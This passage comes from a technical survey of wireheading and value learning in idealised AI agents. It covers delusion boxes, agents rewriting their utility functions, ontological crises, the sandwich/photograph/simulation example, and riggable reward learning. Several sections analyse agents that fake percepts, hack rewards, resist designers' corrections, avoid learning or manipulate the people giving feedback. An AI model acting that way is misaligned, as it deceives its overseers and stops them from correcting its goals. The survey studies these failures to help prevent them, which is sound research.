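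$$P(\text{right})=\frac{1+(1-2\times 0.01)^m}{2}=\frac{1+0.98^m}{2}$$

Because of the way the rules combine the variables, only four in every seven unseen updates of $s$ bear on a given guess.

| Updates of $s$ the agent has missed | Chances of a flip that bear on the guess ($m$) | Probability of a right guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 17 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 87 | 50 | 0.68 |

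The probability falls towards 0.5, which is what the agent would get by tossing a coin. The agent can make its observations show anything, but its utility depends on $r$, which those observations don't change.

The noise matters because, as Hibbard notes, an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment no longer needs to observe anything. In the formula, 0.98 becomes 1 and the guess is always right, however long the agent has been blind. The agent would have no reason to prefer either true or false observations, so even a slight penalty for looking could make it choose false ones. A nearly deterministic environment has almost the same problem. If $s$ flipped with a probability of one in a million, then at $m=50$ the agent would still be right with probability 0.99995.

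In Hibbard's second example, the agent has to predict a variable $s$ that it can observe directly. The environment redraws $s$ at random every fourth step and otherwise keeps it unchanged, so the agent can be certain on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth. Its average utility is $(3+0.5)/4=0.875$ with the box off and 0.5 with the box permanently on.

That result depends on attaching the utility function to $s$. The agent's model also contains the observation $o$, which equals $s$ whenever the box is off. Hibbard assumes that the description "the variable that is observed" refers to $s$. If it referred to $o$ instead, the agent could turn on the box, set $o$ to match its own previous guess, and score 1 every time.

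He also states that two examples do not prove anything about a broad class of agents. In the first example, the agent's actions do not affect the environment, so the agent never has to choose between improving the world and faking the evidence. In theory, the law of total expectation covers that choice for an agent whose model and updates meet the law's conditions.

### Changing the utility function

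An agent with no reason to fake its percepts might still change the function that evaluates them. Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter give the example of a chess agent that sends its moves through a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it send a command instead of a move, and the command sets its utility function to 1 for every possible history. Whether it sends the command depends on how it evaluates plans:

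| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Who it assumes will choose its later actions | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have at each later step | its present or its changed self | sends the command |
| Ignorant | its present one | its present self | is indifferent to the change |
| Realistic | its present one | its changed self | makes only harmless changes |

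The hedonistic agent's reason is simple arithmetic. If utility is at most 1 per step, and each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, no plan can be worth more than

$$1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ this is 10, and the command guarantees the full 10 however badly the agent plays afterwards. The ignorant agent gains nothing by sending the command, but it doesn't realise that doing so would make it play worse, so it could ruin itself by accident.

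In the proof for the realistic agent, each action includes choosing the policy that will act next. If a policy would respond badly to some percept, as judged by the agent's original utility function, choosing it would lower the agent's expected utility, because the agent gives every percept a nonzero probability. The agent therefore chooses a better policy. The same reasoning applies to every later policy.

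A commenter on Heinisch's post suggested a small game that makes the difference concrete. The agent sends A or B, and later sends A or B again. In between, a program changes its payoffs:

| Messages | Original payoff | Changed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

After the change, the agent will send B regardless of what it sent first. An ignorant agent begins with A, expecting to send A again, but gets −1 by its original payoffs. A hedonistic agent also begins with A, because it expects the changed payoff of 10. A realistic agent begins with B and gets 1.

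It is easy to choose the wrong agent design. Heinisch compared three similar agents and ended up favouring the hedonistic agent, which maximises whatever utility it will experience at each later step. In the discussion below the post, Heinisch accepted that this agent would probably take an offer of permanent maximal utility.

Hibbard had proved that an agent would not modify its utility function, on three assumptions: a constant discount rate, an environment that can't read or alter the agent's program, and an agent that changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement. Everitt and his co-authors dropped the third assumption. They point out that Hibbard showed only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, which is also true of ignorant agents. Their theorem covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties at random. It applies only to situations the agent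 reaches, so a later policy may be bad for situations that never arise.

The theorem allows the agent to make any modification at any time, which is more than a real machine could do, and this strengthens the result. The assumption that the agent already knows which of its actions will modify it is more doubtful. The authors themselves call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", because they measure performance by the original utility function, which the agent maximises.

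That becomes a problem when the original function is wrong. In the game above, a realistic agent that could block the program would get 10 instead of 1, so it should be willing to give up almost 9 units to block it. But its designers might be using the program to correct a mistake. Everitt and his co-authors list this resistance to correction among the agent's defects. They add that if the utility function is supposed to change as the agent learns, the agent may modify itself to stop learning. It may also stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers expected utility.

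The theorem also doesn't rule out tampering with the percepts. As the authors note, the chess agent could leave its utility function alone and alter the chess program so that it reports wins. To prevent both kinds of cheating, a designer has to combine a utility function based on the state of the board, as inferred from the percepts, with an agent that judges all its plans by that function.

### An agent with only sensory data

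Another comment on Heinisch's post objects that an agent can rely only on sensory data, so it is hard to see how it could tell real utility from apparent utility.

An agent can pursue something it doesn't observe, so this is mistaken if it means otherwise. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He believes they are in the kitchen, and that they are resting because he can't hear them. He cares about their happiness and judges it from what he believes about them. A film on television changes what he sees without changing what he believes about the dogs. An agent can do the same if it uses its model to choose actions by their expected effect on the unobserved state. It never has to compare that state with the percept directly.

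The objection is right, though, that the difficulty moves to the model. Hibbard discussed this in a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), and was not very worried. He wrote that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. His example was that if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

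This reply seems too hasty, because mistakes about sensors are harder to correct than mistakes about pistols. If an agent wrongly believes that a spray cleans its lens, when the spray leaves an image of an apricot there, the percepts it goes on receiving will be consistent with that belief.

Planning makes matters worse because an agent searches for the plan with the highest predicted value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honestly placing the apricot is worth 0.90. The agent also considers 1,000 plans that are worth 0. Its model values 999 of them correctly but predicts 0.95 for the last one, so the agent picks it. An error rate of 0.1% is enough to make the agent choose a worthless plan, and a wider search would turn up more plans that the model overvalues.

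The model-based agent still has an advantage over a reward maximiser, because a better model reduces its mistakes. With an accurate model, it would predict that the spray doesn't help. A reward maximiser with a better model gets better at finding ways to control its reward.

An agent with an accurate model of the world can still have a bad utility function. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) assume that a future AI will have a utility function over states of affairs, and cite Dewey and Hibbard for the idea. They then consider a very capable machine whose utility function values human pleasure, defined by activity in certain parts of the brain. It could use drugs or surgery to make every sensation people have maximally pleasurable. Such a machine would be pursuing a real state of the world, and its beliefs about that state might be perfectly accurate.

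### General utility functions for AIXI

Dewey's and Hibbard's proposals raise the question of what AIXI itself would look like with a different goal. The post *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* makes a small change to Hutter's formula. AIXI multiplies the rewards in a history by the total weight of the programs that could have produced it. The post moves the value inside the sum over programs, so that it can depend on the program:

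$$\sum_{q:\,q(a_1\dots a_m)=e_1\dots e_m}U(q,a_1\dots a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Two programs can produce identical camera images, one by simulating an apricot and the other by simulating a picture of one. AIXI has to give them the same value because their percepts are the same. The new function can give them different values, and the agent that uses it, unlike Hibbard's, averages over all the programs that fit its history. The post's conclusion that there is no danger of wireheading is too strong, because it assumes that $U$ can determine whether an arbitrary program simulates an apricot.

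A different problem arises when the agent's life has no fixed end. In the post's example, the agent gets $1-1/n$ if it first chooses action $b$ at step $n$, and 0 if it never does. Waiting one more step is always slightly better, so the agent waits forever and gets 0.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) use an almost identical example. They believe they are the first to rigorously define a general class of utility functions for AIXI, and they suggest that a utility function users can specify may be desirable for alignment. Their function assigns a value to every history of actions and percepts, without needing a reward. They prove that a best policy exists if the function is continuous, meaning that two histories get nearly the same value if they agree for long enough. The post had imposed a similar condition.

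Continuity excludes the waiting example, but it also excludes some harmless goals. "Place an apricot at some point, no matter when" fails the test because two histories can be identical for a million steps before an apricot appears in one and never in the other. The goal would satisfy the condition if an apricot's value fell toward zero the later it arrived. Alternatively, the post suggests settling for a policy whose value is within some tiny amount of the best achievable.

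Wyeth and Hutter spend most of the paper on histories that stop. Some of the programs AIXI considers eventually stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. This could mean that the agent has died, or that the program has stopped making predictions and the agent doesn't know what comes next. For the second interpretation, they consider an agent that assumes the worst possible continuation.

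The choice of interpretation can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ is weighted by $2^{-t}$. If ending means death, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3. Under the other interpretation, the agent assumes that rewards continue at the lowest possible level, which here is 1. This adds 2/3 to the value of action 2, for a total of 4/3, so the agent prefers it. Wyeth and Hutter note that ignorance alone does not justify such pessimism, but they consider it partly because it makes the values easier to approximate by computation.

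When an agent has a goal about its environment, what happens after its history ends can still matter to that goal. An apricot, for example, can stay on the plate after the agent has been switched off. Wyeth and Hutter's definition allows for this because it lets designers assign any value to a history that stops, provided the utility function stays continuous. Designers could base that value on the expected condition of the plate. But the function still takes a history as input rather than a world-state, so they would have to build in the inference from history to world-state, as Dewey did.

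Other recent work on universal agents still uses a reward. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) includes it in the percept, as Hutter did, and the paper's agent works with the total reward over a fixed number of steps. A model-free agent learns the value of its actions without first learning how the environment works, so it would have no model of the plate to which designers could attach a utility function.

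## Picking out the intended feature in the agent's model (from 2011)

An agent may have a good model of the room and still not know which part of that model is the apricot. Hibbard wanted designers to write descriptions in advance, which the agent would match to structures it had learned. But a learned model may have no variable that fits "apricot", or several that nearly fit. The variables can also change whenever the agent finds a better model.

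### When the model changes

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is the earliest detailed treatment of this last difficulty. De Blanc uses "ontology" to mean the agent's model of what exists and how those things behave. He imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers specified through the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, which may contain no well-defined atoms, it can no longer calculate how well it is doing. This is an ontological crisis, and the agent can't plan until it has translated its goal into the new model.

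A goal defined on percepts, like AIXI's, avoids the crisis, because the possible percepts stay the same whichever model the agent uses. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory, since a reward signal is "only a proxy" for changes in the environment.

His own method translates a utility function from an old model $O_0$ to a new one $O_1$. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. A matrix $T^a$ gives the probability of moving from one state to another after action $a$, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each percept in each state. The translation $\tau$ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, so the value of a new state $s$ is an average of old values:

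$$U_1(s)=\sum_{s'}\tau(s'\mid s)\,U_0(s')$$

To find $\tau$, he also looks for a reverse translation $\sigma$, from old states to new ones, and requires each model to be able to stand in for the other. An agent in a new state could predict the effect of an action directly. Or it could translate the state into the old model, make the prediction there, and translate the result forward again. The two predictions should agree as closely as possible, and so should the models' predictions about percepts. He measures disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as the second gives less probability to what the first expects. The best pair of translations minimises

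$$\sum_a\Big[D(T_1^a\,\|\,\sigma T_0^a\tau)+D(T_0^a\,\|\,\tau T_1^a\sigma)\Big]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\tau)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\sigma)$$

(The last two terms follow the paper's description in words. Its displayed formula has an extra matrix in each, and the dimensions don't match.)

De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. The agent can move left or right, sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between, and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a simple search for a translation between the two models ten times from random starting points. The best translation matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the middle cell almost equally between the two old inner cells. As one would hope, the right end kept its value of 1 and every other cell got 0.

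The right end is an easy case because the agent can see it. Suppose the agent had instead wanted to stand in the third of the four cells. In the new model, the published translation would then give the middle cell a value of 0.496 and the fourth cell a value of 1, so the agent would stop one step short of the right end. "Second from the right" is a sensible reading of the old goal, but so is "third from the left", and the structure of the two models doesn't determine which one the designers meant.

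The method has a more serious problem if the agent can fake its percepts. Suppose the old model has only two states, one in which an apricot is on the plate and the camera shows it, and one in which the plate is empty and the camera shows that. The new model adds a third, in which the plate is empty but a picture in front of the camera shows an apricot. Let $p$ be the probability with which $\tau$ translates this third state as "apricot". The new model is certain that the camera will show an apricot, while the translated old model predicts this with probability $p$, so the disagreement about percepts is

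$$D=-\ln p$$

This is zero at $p=1$ and infinite at $p=0$. The terms for actions might lower $p$ below 1, but they can't lower it to 0, so the picture always keeps some of the apricot's value. The old model could not represent a misleading camera, and the translation has the same limitation.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc and too slow for large models, and said he hoped to open the subject to further work. He also suggested that designers might keep a single model, give utilities for only some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest.

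### A sandwich, a photograph and a simulation

A proposal from 2016 takes that form, with a single example state. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, wanted systems that robustly pursue goals about their environment, even when they could interfere with whatever the designers used to specify those goals. They called this the problem of generalizable environmental goals. They considered Dewey's and Hibbard's work a good general framework, but one that requires designers to specify three things:

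- the type of the world-state, meaning what a description of the world consists of;
- a prior over utility functions, meaning which goals the agent considers possible and how probable each one is before any evidence;
- a model that links utility functions, changes of state and observations, so that the agent knows what a label or a button press is evidence of.

The ideal agent is easy to define once we have a type of world-state, a prior, and a link to observations. Treating reward as evidence about the goal helps with the link to observations, but it doesn't specify the other two.

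Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that should put food in a room. Trainers teach it with a camera, a scale and a person at a button. As with the apricot, a good enough fake would produce the same signals, so this training suggests the goal without specifying it. More elaborate sensors are harder to fool, but they doubted that adding such sensors would keep working against very capable systems.

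They assume instead that the system has learned a model with a detailed state $S$. A person places a sandwich in the room while the system watches, and whatever state the system then believes the world to be in becomes the goal state $G$. A function $\varphi$ condenses each state to a short list of numbers, its features. The utility of a state is higher the closer its features are to those of $G$:

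$$U(S)=-\lVert\varphi(S)-\varphi(G)\rVert^2$$

The highest possible value is 0, for an exact match. The approach now depends on $\varphi$ separating real sandwiches from fakes. Taylor and colleagues compare three states. In state A, the system has put a real sandwich in the room. In state B, it has put a photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and has tricked the person into pressing the button. In state C, it has unplugged its sensors and connected them to a delusion box that simulates a room with a sandwich.

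Each of these invented features is 1 if the reading matches the original sandwich, except that the real sandwich in state A weighs 10% more.

| State | Front view | Weight | Button | View after moving the camera | $U$ from the first three features | $U$ from all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G (original sandwich) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A (real sandwich) | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
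| B (photograph and rock) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| C (simulation) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first three features describe only current sensor readings, and on those features the photograph scores higher than the sandwich. Taylor and colleagues suggest choosing $\varphi$ so that it also helps predict what the system would observe after various actions. If the system moved the camera, it would see the edge of a sheet of paper in state B but still see a sandwich in state A. To help predict this difference, $\varphi$ needs something like the fourth feature, which lowers state B to −1.

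This change doesn't rule out state C, because the simulation can also respond to the command to move the camera. With these numbers, C even gets a higher utility than state A, since a simulated sandwich can match the original to the gram and a real one can't. Adding more features of this kind wouldn't help, because if $\varphi(S)$ depends only on the percepts that would follow from $S$, two states with the same future percepts have the same features and therefore the same utility. Taylor and colleagues point out that making a sandwich would probably be easier for a system than building a virtual world, so they expect the problem mainly in very difficult tasks.

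Their tentative remedy is to consider how the system got into state C. Just before entering the simulation, in a state they call $C_{t-1}$, the system could still turn back and see that there was no sandwich. Its features there are therefore far from those of a room with a sandwich. By the triangle inequality,

$$\lVert\varphi(C)-\varphi(G)\rVert\ \ge\ \lVert\varphi(C_{t-1})-\varphi(G)\rVert-\lVert\varphi(C)-\varphi(C_{t-1})\rVert$$

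If designers restrict $\varphi$ to features that change slowly, the last term is small, so C must also be far from $G$. Suppose all four features are 0 in $C_{t-1}$, which puts it at a distance of 2 from $G$, and the feature vector can move a distance of at most 0.5 per step. Then C is at least 1.5 from $G$, and its utility is at most −2.25.

But the restriction applies to real sandwiches too. If someone sets one down on an empty table in a single step, slow features will take several steps to register it. A patient system might also get around the restriction by making its exit from the simulation slightly less likely to work at each step, so that its predictions change gradually. Taylor and colleagues thought the restriction worth exploring but said it still needed to be formalised and studied.

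### Pointing at a cause or learning not to tamper

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the sandwich example, also proposed the toy problem on Arbital. In it, $E_1$ stands for the apricot, and a wider range of action gives the agent easier ways to get reward. The aim is to build an agent that behaves as if it wanted $E_1$ to be 1, and that uses any wider range of action to achieve this more effectively.

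That requirement rules out the trivial solution of switching off the agent's learning. The agent must also eventually be able to interfere with its camera, for instance by putting a television screen in front of it. Otherwise the agent might have learned only to produce a certain pattern of pixels, and an observer would mistake this for a goal about the apricot.

One approach is to identify the cause. Designers could assume that the environment is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which, with probabilities attached. They would then look for a way to single out $E_1$ while the agent is passive and can't disturb the signals, and build an agent that keeps optimising $E_1$ after it gains more freedom. Arbital describes what an algorithm for this should do but doesn't provide one.

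The other approach is to train the agent not to tamper. Each time its range widens, the agent finds a new way to get reward without an apricot, and an additional signal $Q$ marks this as fake. After several rounds, the designers switch off $Q$, keep widening the range, and test whether the agent also avoids kinds of tampering it hasn't encountered. They can't rely on $Q$ permanently, because a capable agent could eventually interfere with $Q$ as well.

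Yudkowsky thought the training approach was much closer to something people could try with existing software, but he also thought it was an ad hoc answer to a deep problem, because someone else might interfere with the button. If a visitor tapes it down, an agent that has learned only to avoid its own tampering hasn't broken any rule, and it now receives reward whatever it does, so it has no reason to bother with apricots. An agent with the goal $E_1$ still has as much reason to bother with them as before. He allowed that, in the best case, an agent trained not to tamper might solve the problem by learning to identify causes.

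### Easy and hard wireheading

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, divides wireheading into an easy problem and a hard one, according to where the evaluation of outcomes comes from. The easy problem is the reward maximiser's incentive to hack its reward system, which Dewey's observation-utility maximiser doesn't have. The hard problem arises when designers can't write down the utility function they want, perhaps because it should capture how much a person likes a plan. They have to define that liking somehow, and an agent can usually manipulate whatever the definition depends on, including the person.

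His example is a system that learns to build bridges from labelled examples. If a classifier judges camera images, the agent can show the camera a video of a bridge. Trainers can add such videos as negative examples, but they would have to anticipate every trick, and the agent keeps learning while the classifier stays fixed.

It seems better to let the classifier judge states of the agent's world model, which the agent learns separately by trying to predict well. The classifier then rejects a video of a bridge for the right reason, because the model contains no actual bridge. When the model changes in an ontological crisis, the system relearns the classifier from the original examples, which is simpler than translating between the old and new models.

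Because people supplied the labels, the classifier might learn that "building a bridge" means "a situation that people recorded and labelled as building a bridge", which would fit the examples at least as well as the intended meaning. Negative examples can't correct this, because ruling out the wrong meaning would require an example labelled both as building a bridge and as not building one.

The wrong meaning, "what people labelled", fits the examples better but takes longer to describe, so the learner won't necessarily choose it. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and the labellers got 20 of them wrong. A learner that favours short explanations, as AIXI does, can keep the intended meaning only by listing the 20 exceptions. There are about $3.4\times10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 examples out of 1,000, so the list takes about 138 bits. The learner will prefer the wrong meaning if describing the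 labelling process takes fewer bits than that. If the labellers made no mistakes, the learner will choose the intended meaning because it is simpler, but every systematic error favours the wrong one.

Demski suggests having people judge the hypotheses as well as the examples. The system could ask them about made-up cases, such as a bridge in a world where nobody is watching or labelling anything. This would be a bridge under the intended meaning but not under the unintended one. For this to work, the system would have to explain its model in terms people understand, which he regards as a large problem of its own.

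### Values that depend on someone else's model

An AI that serves a person has to translate a goal defined in that person's model, whereas an agent in an ontological crisis has to translate its own goal from one model to another. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) represents the person as choosing actions to maximise $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]$, where $X$ contains the variables in the person's own model of the world. Most of these are latent variables, including trees, cars and other people's happiness. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in the AI's model, correspond to those variables, and what "correspond" means.

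People care about how things are, not just about their own estimates, so an AI that merely made them believe others were happy would have failed. But they care about objects in their own model of the world, and some of these may not exist. If someone values the happiness of ghosts, an AI that knows there are no ghosts has nothing to improve. The concept "tree" is more promising because trees are a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree helps to predict the others. Even an AI with a very different model could therefore find the same pattern.

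If the AI plans with the person's model, it inherits that model's mistakes. If it plans with its own, more accurate model, that model may not contain the variables that $u$ takes as inputs.

Wentworth gives the example of an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. Few of the pictures show it, and those that do mostly show news broadcasts, so the AI may learn that the person objects to genocide appearing in the news. Ranking the AI's actions instead would require the person to foresee their consequences, even for actions that the person's model doesn't include.

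Watching what people do has a similar limit. Suppose someone's utility is a sum, $u(X)=\sum_i f_i(X_i)$, and a decision affects only $X_3$. Their choice then depends only on $f_3(X_3)$, so it contains no information about the other terms. If one of those terms is the happiness of strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect, their behaviour won't show that they care about it.

People also don't always find out how well things went. Wentworth imagines someone paying to have their name engraved on a plaque that a spacecraft will carry out of the solar system. If somebody removes the plaque just before launch, the customer has lost something they wanted and may never know.

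### Rewards that nobody perceives

The plaque raises the question of whether an agent can learn to do well on a measure it doesn't see. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy (2019) argues that it can, provided some experiment could reveal the reward. For example, a donor in Dominica who pays for malaria prevention in Africa doesn't see the result, but somebody could in principle check it.

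In her counterexample, an agent chooses between two actions at every step. One always leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which and can't find out by experimenting, because its percepts are always the same. If it starts out thinking both possibilities are equally likely, it can expect an average of 0.5 per step however long it tries. Suppose the starting state is worth 0.5 and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The agent can then expect a total of 5, while an agent that knew the right action would get 9.5.

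Dewey's approach replaces the hidden reward with its expected value given the history. This leaves the agent's expected utility unchanged but conceals this loss, because the calculated reward is always 0.5 and the agent seems to be doing as well as any agent could.

Kosoy therefore assigns rewards to what she calls instrumental states. An instrumental state consists of the probabilities of all future percepts under every possible way of acting, so two states in a model that give the same probabilities count as one. She also requires the reward to change smoothly with these probabilities, and a state equivalent to a coin toss between two others to be worth their average.

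She proves that for every reward function of this kind with values between 0 and 1, there is an experiment that eventually ends and a way to score its results between −2 and 2, such that the average score equals the reward of the starting state, though any single score could be far off.

The experiment can also be destructive. Her example is an agent that wants paperclips to exist inside a closed box. It shapes scrap metal with levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to look in, but this makes the machinery ruin whatever is there. So the agent has to open the shutter now and then to learn how the levers work, and otherwise keep it closed, even though it can't see the paperclips it makes.

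Another example is a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It sees everything in the room but doesn't know which metal is heavier until it weighs a ball. For problems of this type, Kosoy proves that the agent's average loss relative to an agent that knew the environment from the start shrinks towards zero as it gives more weight to the distant future. The proof assumes, among other things, that no mistake is irreversible and that the experiments have a limited expected length. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, by Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, later addressed the same practical difficulty, that an agent can't always observe its rewards and may need to ask a human for them.

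Rewards on instrumental states don't run into ontological crises, because any model that predicts percepts also determines which instrumental state the agent is in. But such rewards can't depend on anything that never shows up in percepts. In a later review of *The Pointers Problem*, Kosoy outlined an agent without this restriction. Its designers fix a loose model that contains the things they care about but leaves much of those things' behavior unspecified. Every hypothesis the agent considers must come with a map $\iota$ from its own states to states of the loose model, and the reward of a state $s$ is $r(\iota(s))$. This resembles de Blanc's translation, except that each hypothesis comes with its translation, so the agent never has to search for one.

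### Two states with the same percepts for ever

If the simulation in state C is perfect and the system can never leave it, states A and C are the same instrumental state, so a reward of Kosoy's original kind must value them equally. The condition that lets an agent learn about its reward by experiment therefore also removes the distinction between A and C, which is the one the designers care about most.

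The same thing happens when an agent dies. If it receives only a blank percept from then on, all the ways the world might continue after its death count as one instrumental state. So a bodyguard robot could not value dying to save someone more than dying for nothing. Kosoy recognised this as a limitation and proposed letting rewards after death depend on unobservable states, with a human adviser to steer the agent away from irreversible mistakes.

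Kosoy considers rewards that depend on the agent's history as well as the instrumental state. If the agent built its own delusion box, its history records that, so such a reward could value C below A. The reward stops being measurable if the agent loses its memory. Also, for any policy, some reward of this type makes it optimal, so designers still have to know which reward to write.

The record doesn't help if somebody else installed the box without the agent noticing. Let $q_A$ be the hypothesis that the sandwich is real and $q_C$ the hypothesis that it is simulated. If both give the same probability to every history, Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds where they started:

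$$\frac{P(q_A\mid h)}{P(q_C\mid h)}=\frac{P(q_A)}{P(q_C)}$$

An agent that begins with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a real sandwich will still have those odds after a million observations. Its estimate of the utility depends on the prior its designers gave it and the values they assigned to the two states. Kosoy's review leaves open what an agent could be guaranteed to learn when it can't distinguish between its hypotheses.

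An agent that already values A and C differently can act on the difference, because it decides whether to enter the simulation while it can still see the table. Teaching an agent the difference is harder, because labels that depend only on percepts would be the same for both states. Demski's made-up cases might work, since people could read a description of each state and say which one contains lunch. They would need to understand the description, and it would have to include everything that matters.

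## Treating reward as evidence about the goal (from 2015)

An agent can plan without knowing exactly what its designers want, as long as it has a set of possible utility functions and a probability for each. In value learning, the agent treats feedback as evidence about which of these functions is right, instead of as the thing to maximise. Dewey's 2011 formula for such an agent is

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{h_m}P(h_m\mid h_{k-1},a)\sum_{U}P(U\mid h_m)\,U(h_m)$$

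The inner sum scores a complete history with each candidate utility function $U$, weighting each score by the probability of $U$ given that history. The outer sum averages over the histories that action $a$ might lead to. An observation-utility maximiser has one fixed utility function in place of the inner sum. A value learner needs a prior over utility functions and a rule, $P(U\mid h_m)$, for learning from feedback. If designers choose the rule badly, the agent has an incentive to manipulate which utility function it learns.

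### Learning that the agent cannot steer

Suppose the fruit-placing agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the person wants apricots and a 30% chance that they want cherries (these numbers and those below are invented). The agent can ask which fruit they want. Someone who wants apricots says "apricots" 90% of the time, and someone who wants cherries says "apricots" 20% of the time.

| Answer | Probability of this answer | Probability afterwards that the person wants apricots |
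|---|---|---|
| "apricots" | 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69 | 0.63/0.69 ≈ 0.91 |
| "cherries" | 0.07 + 0.24 = 0.31 | 0.07/0.31 ≈ 0.23 |

Either answer changes the agent's mind, but the average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, is $0.63+0.07=0.70$, which is where it started. This is the law of total expectation again, applied to beliefs about the goal. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, derives it for any hypothesis $H$ and any observation $o$ that may or may not occur:

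$$P(H\mid o)P(o)+P(H\mid \neg o)P(\neg o)=P(H\wedge o)+P(H\wedge\neg o)=P(H)$$

Bribing the person to say "apricots" is like holding a picture up to the camera. An agent that takes the bribe into account stays at 0.70, but one whose rule ignores the bribe would move to 0.91 every time. The second agent could predict this before paying, so it has a reason to pay if apricots are easier to find than cherries.

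### Cake or death

Armstrong illustrates such failures with an agent that assigns probability 0.5 to each of two goals, baking cakes and killing people. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 under the matching goal. Before acting, it can ask which goal is right, and it will fully adopt the answer. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, with an expected utility of $0.5\times3=1.5$.

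When both answers seem equally likely, Dewey's formula favours asking. The agent would end up with either one cake or three deaths, valued in full under the goal it had learned, for an average of 2. But designers can easily make the small mistake of having the agent judge its later actions by its present, evenly split values. Asking is then worth only $0.5\times0.5\times1+0.5\times0.5\times3=1$, so the agent prefers not to learn.

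Correcting that mistake isn't enough if the agent has already worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking is now worth 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask and causes three deaths. This happens because the agent changes its goal only when someone gives the answer, whereas an agent that followed the rules of probability would have changed its goal as soon as it predicted the answer.

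Armstrong's first remedy is to require that no action change the expected probability of any utility function, a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. He then found a case that gets around it. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which before it acts. Its expected utility is 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the right goal is whichever is harder, this falls to 1, so the agent would rather not hear it. Yet the probability of "cake" is 0.5 throughout. Armstrong therefore strengthened the condition so that it must hold given any fact $H$:

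$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(U\mid H,a)\big]=P(U\mid H)$$

An agent meets this condition automatically if it has a single probability distribution over facts and goals in which its actions do not affect which goal is right. Armstrong did not know how to design such an agent in practice, and thought the condition might be too strong to be useful.

His alternative is to pay the agent for changing its mind. When the programmers replace utility function $u$ with $v$, the agent's new utility becomes

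$$v-\mathbb{E}[v\mid u\to v]+\mathbb{E}[u\mid u\to u]$$

where $u\to v$ means that the change goes through and $u\to u$ that it fails. If the agent expects 10 from keeping $u$ and 3 from pursuing $v$, it receives a bonus of 7 for switching. It therefore expects 10 either way and has no reason to prevent or encourage the change. This indifference has costs, because the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain by its present values. It may also fail to look after the mechanism that updates its values.

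### Choosing which parent to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, made these conditions more precise. Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what the first parent they ask tells them. Banking is worth 10 to a child who has learned to want it, and medicine is worth only 1. The same rule for learning can be safe or unsafe, depending on what the child believes about the parents:

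| What the child believes | What asking does | Term |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but on which career is a coin toss | reveals a fact that was already settled | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | leaves the odds at 50–50, though the choice of parent can change the result | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | lets the child pick a career by picking a parent | riggable |

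Learning is uninfluenceable if the right reward function $R$ depends only on the environment $\mu$, so that the agent's history matters only as evidence about $\mu$:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

A learning process is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still lead to very bad behaviour. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Rewarding a white win and rewarding a black win each still have a probability of one half, but the agent will reverse the reward because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

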